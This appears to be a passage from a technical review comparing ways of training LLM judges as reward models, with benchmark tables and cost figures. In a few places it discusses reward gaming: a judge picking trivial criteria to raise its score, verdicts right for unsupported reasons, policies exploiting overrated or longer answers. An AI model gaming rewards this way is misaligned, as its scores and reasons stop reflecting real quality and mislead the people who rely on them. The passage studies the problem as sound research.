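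R_crit is the share of criteria on which the judge's marks match the probe's, and R_fmt rewards correct formatting. Suppose the judge writes five criteria and marks all of them for answer A, and the probe's marks match on three. If A is the right winner and the format is correct, the reward is 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. A judge that chose A and matched the probe on all five would get 2.2.

Because the terms are added, a wrong verdict with perfect agreement on the criteria earns 0 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, the same as a right verdict with no agreement. In RightDiff's tests, adding the two rewards worked worse than multiplying them, for the same reason. The probe also doesn't measure whether a criterion matters, so a judge could raise R_crit by choosing trivial criteria on which the result is obvious.

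A second training signal addresses the choice of criteria. After the judge has written its evaluation, the team gives the same model the teacher's rubric and measures how much more or less probable each token of the evaluation becomes. Training then weights each token by a gate, σ(5Δ), where Δ is the change in its log-probability, so tokens that the rubric makes more probable count more. A token with Δ = 0.5 gets a gate of 0.92, about twelve times the 0.08 that a token with Δ = −0.5 gets. The rubric and the probe are needed only in training.

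Chen and colleagues measured the effect on HelpSteer3, using reference evaluations that Qwen3.5-Plus derived from the human comments. Process consistency measures how well the judge's criteria match the human ones. Local accuracy is the share of matched criteria that the judge gets right.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's examples only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
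| Then outcome-only reward | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Then without the rubric signal | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Then without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
| Then both signals | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

The probe accounts for most of the gain in local accuracy and the rubric for most of the gain in consistency, which are the parts they target. Even with the full method, consistency is only about 35%, so the judge still often chooses different criteria from the human annotators.

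The full method improves benchmark accuracy only slightly. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 85.3% on RewardBench and 74.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 83.5% and 73.2% for the outcome-only reward. Training the probe also helped. Replacing the trained 4-billion-parameter probe with an untrained Qwen3-32B lowered the scores to 84.3% and 73.5%, while a trained 8-billion-parameter probe did about as well as the 4-billion-parameter one.

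In this study, outcome-only training raised RM-Bench accuracy from 72.1% to 73.2%, but in RightDiff's it lowered accuracy. The two studies trained models of different sizes on the same pool of about 109,000 pairs. It is therefore unclear whether rewarding only the verdict harms accuracy on hard pairs.

### Evidence from R-Align

RightDiff shares five of its seven authors with STEP-GRM, so the two papers don't confirm each other independently. R-Align, a training method from Lai and colleagues, comes from another group and appeared earlier in 2026. In R-Align, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for every training pair. During training, GPT-OSS-120B identifies the deciding factors in that explanation and answers yes or no on whether the judge's reasons name them. The judge gets a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and the answer is yes. There is no partial credit, so a right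 verdict with half the right reasons may earn nothing.

All three groups ran their judges on HelpSteer3. The table shows each result before reinforcement learning, after training with an outcome-only reward, and after training that also rewarded the reasons. Lower is better for the measure of unsupported reasons.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Measure of the reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RightDiff | 74.5 → 75.1 → 77.7 | Right verdict, unsupported reasons | 10.8 → 22.5 → 4.6 |
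| STEP-GRM | 72.8 → 74.9 → 76.7 | Local accuracy | 58.6 → 54.3 → 65.8 |
| R-Align, 8 billion parameters | 72.9 → 72.9 → 73.1 | Right verdict, unsupported reasons | 45.8 → 44.6 → 34.6 |
| R-Align, 14 billion parameters | 74.1 → 75.5 → 76.3 | Right verdict, unsupported reasons | 40.0 → 46.9 → 29.2 |

The outcome-only reward never lowered verdict accuracy here, but it made the reasons worse in three of the four cases and hardly changed them in the fourth, R-Align's smaller model. Rewarding the reasons too improved them in every case and raised verdict accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points over the outcome-only reward. Scores differ so much between RightDiff and R-Align partly because RightDiff's starting model had already learned from the teacher's examples.

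*Outcome Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the evaluation procedure for STEP-GRM, also proposes supervising the reasons directly. Evidence for the problem therefore comes from more than one group, though all these checks rely on a language model to judge whether the reasons are sound.

R-Align also has the best evidence on downstream performance, because Lai and colleagues used the judges to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The policy averaged 53.9 over eight tests before training. With 8-billion-parameter judges, it reached 58.1 using a judge given no further training, 57.6 using one trained with an outcome-only reward, and 59.7 using one trained with R-Align. With 14-billion-parameter judges, it reached 59.1, 59.4 and 61.7, respectively. Training a judge on verdicts alone therefore improved its verdicts but did almost nothing to improve the policy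 trained with it.

The gains came mostly from open-ended chat tests. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition, the policy's score fell from 67.6 to 58.3 with the smaller outcome-only judge, but only to 64.2 with R-Align. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of two points between policies could partly be chance.

RightDiff and STEP-GRM have weaker evidence of this kind. Both papers used their judges to choose training pairs for DPO, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The resulting policies averaged 48.7 and 48.8 over three measures from two chat benchmarks, compared with 47.1 for an older Skywork scalar model. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it can't find and reinforce new answers that the judge overrates, as PPO can.

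The RightDiff paper also says that its judge resists length shortcuts. On AlpacaEval, its policy's raw win rate rose from 33.5% to 47.1%, but the length-corrected win rate rose only from 36.2% to 42.5%. The correction used to raise the score and now lowers it, so the answers probably got longer.

### The models missing from the tables

The RightDiff paper claims that its model surpasses all open-source reward models, with an average of 81.1 over RewardBench and RM-Bench. The STEP-GRM paper reports an average of 81.5, the highest in its table. Neither paper's table includes the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which scores 93.7 on RewardBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench, an average of 88.2. Its RM-Bench score probably weights every item equally, while the other two papers weight the four domains equally, so part of the gap would come from this difference in averaging.

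*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains another absent model, a branch-and-rethink judge, on the same four public datasets as RightDiff and STEP-GRM. In its first turn, the judge picks a few of nine possible criteria and notes likely problems. In its second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. The reward depends only on the verdict, apart from a penalty for a wrong format.

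The next table compares all of these using Qwen3-8B models. The Skywork scores are as published. The other averages are calculated from each paper's section and domain scores, with RewardBench's four sections weighted equally.

| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench | Chat Hard | RM-Bench, domains equal | RM-Bench, items equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Scalar | 93.7 | not given | not given | 82.6 |
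| Fast-Slow, direct answer | Verdict only, no reasoning | 86.9 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Fast-Slow, reasoning | Outcome-only reward | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 88.2 |
| Branch-and-rethink | Outcome-only reward | 91.0 | 80.1 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| RightDiff | Reasons rewarded | 86.1 | 82.6 | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| STEP-GRM | Reasons rewarded | 87.2 | 84.8 | 75.7 | 78.4 |

RightDiff and STEP-GRM come last on RM-Bench under either average. Two judges trained with an outcome-only reward beat them by about 9 or 10 points, and even the Fast-Slow model's one-token answers score higher. On Chat Hard, where the RightDiff paper claims a particular advantage, RightDiff scores slightly lower than those one-token answers. The evaluation procedures differ in some ways. For example, judging by its number of cases, the Fast-Slow study made three comparisons per RM-Bench item, each in both orders, instead of all nine, but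 this is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

Math is the more likely reason. Branch-and-rethink scores 94.1% on RM-Bench math, while RightDiff scores 75.9%. RightDiff's teacher was instructed to check each response against the criteria without working out the correct answer itself, whereas RM-R1's prompt requires the model to work out the answer. RightDiff and STEP-GRM also limit each judgment to 2,048 tokens and turn off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, while RM-R1's accuracy tended to rise as the limit went from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

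RightDiff and STEP-GRM each beat an outcome-only version of themselves, so these comparisons don't refute the case for rewarding reasons. But the gain is smaller than the differences that come from letting a judge solve the problem and reason at length. None of the results above combine the two approaches, so it is unknown whether rewarding sound reasons would still help a judge as strong as branch-and-rethink.

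The two papers also don't show whether rewarding the reasoning reduces style bias on RM-Bench, because they give scores by domain but not for Easy, Normal and Hard. Both wrongly describe these three groups as levels of how subtle the error is.

The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama-3.1-8B, still outperforms all of these judges. It averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 88.2% for the Fast-Slow model with reasoning, but it was trained on 26 million pairs and the Fast-Slow model on only 20,000. When both are built on Qwen3-8B, the Fast-Slow model scores higher than Skywork's on RM-Bench (88.2% against 82.6%) but lower on RewardBench. A developer without access to Skywork's data might therefore do better with a judge that reasons.

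Scalar models are also more consistent because they score each answer separately. Swapping the order of two answers can't change their verdict, and they can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A generative judge that reads two answers together can make both errors. The RightDiff and STEP-GRM papers reduce the effect of order by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the accuracy, which doubles the number of comparisons in the test.

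### Paying for long judgments

In the Fast-Slow study, the 4-billion-parameter model took 46.5 milliseconds to answer directly and 21.5 seconds with reasoning, over 400 times as long. The larger model took 117 milliseconds and 27.0 seconds. At the larger model's speed, a million comparisons run one after another would take about 313 days with reasoning and 1.4 days without. Batching and more hardware would shorten both times but not change their ratio much. The RM-R1 paper suggests running the judge on one batch while the policy writes the next, so that each step takes only about as long as the slower of the two.

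Wu and colleagues instead let the model reason only when its direct answer is uncertain. They measure uncertainty with two signals from the first token's probabilities. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens other than A and B, which is low when the model gives those tokens substantial probability. The model reasons only if both signals are below thresholds set from the training data. For the larger model, the gap threshold is 0.642, so it never reasons when it puts 90% on A and 10% on B.

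Across the three benchmarks, the larger model answered 38.9% of cases directly. Reasoning could correct the model's wrong direct answer in 1,523 cases, and the rule sent 1,459 of these (95.8%) to reasoning. On RM-Bench, accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.9%, and the model used 22% fewer tokens.

Some of the remaining errors are confident mistakes, which the rule can't catch. The rule also saves the least time where judgments take longest. On JudgeBench, fewer than 10% of the direct answers were confident enough to keep, and the average time per case fell only from 32.1 to 29.0 seconds.
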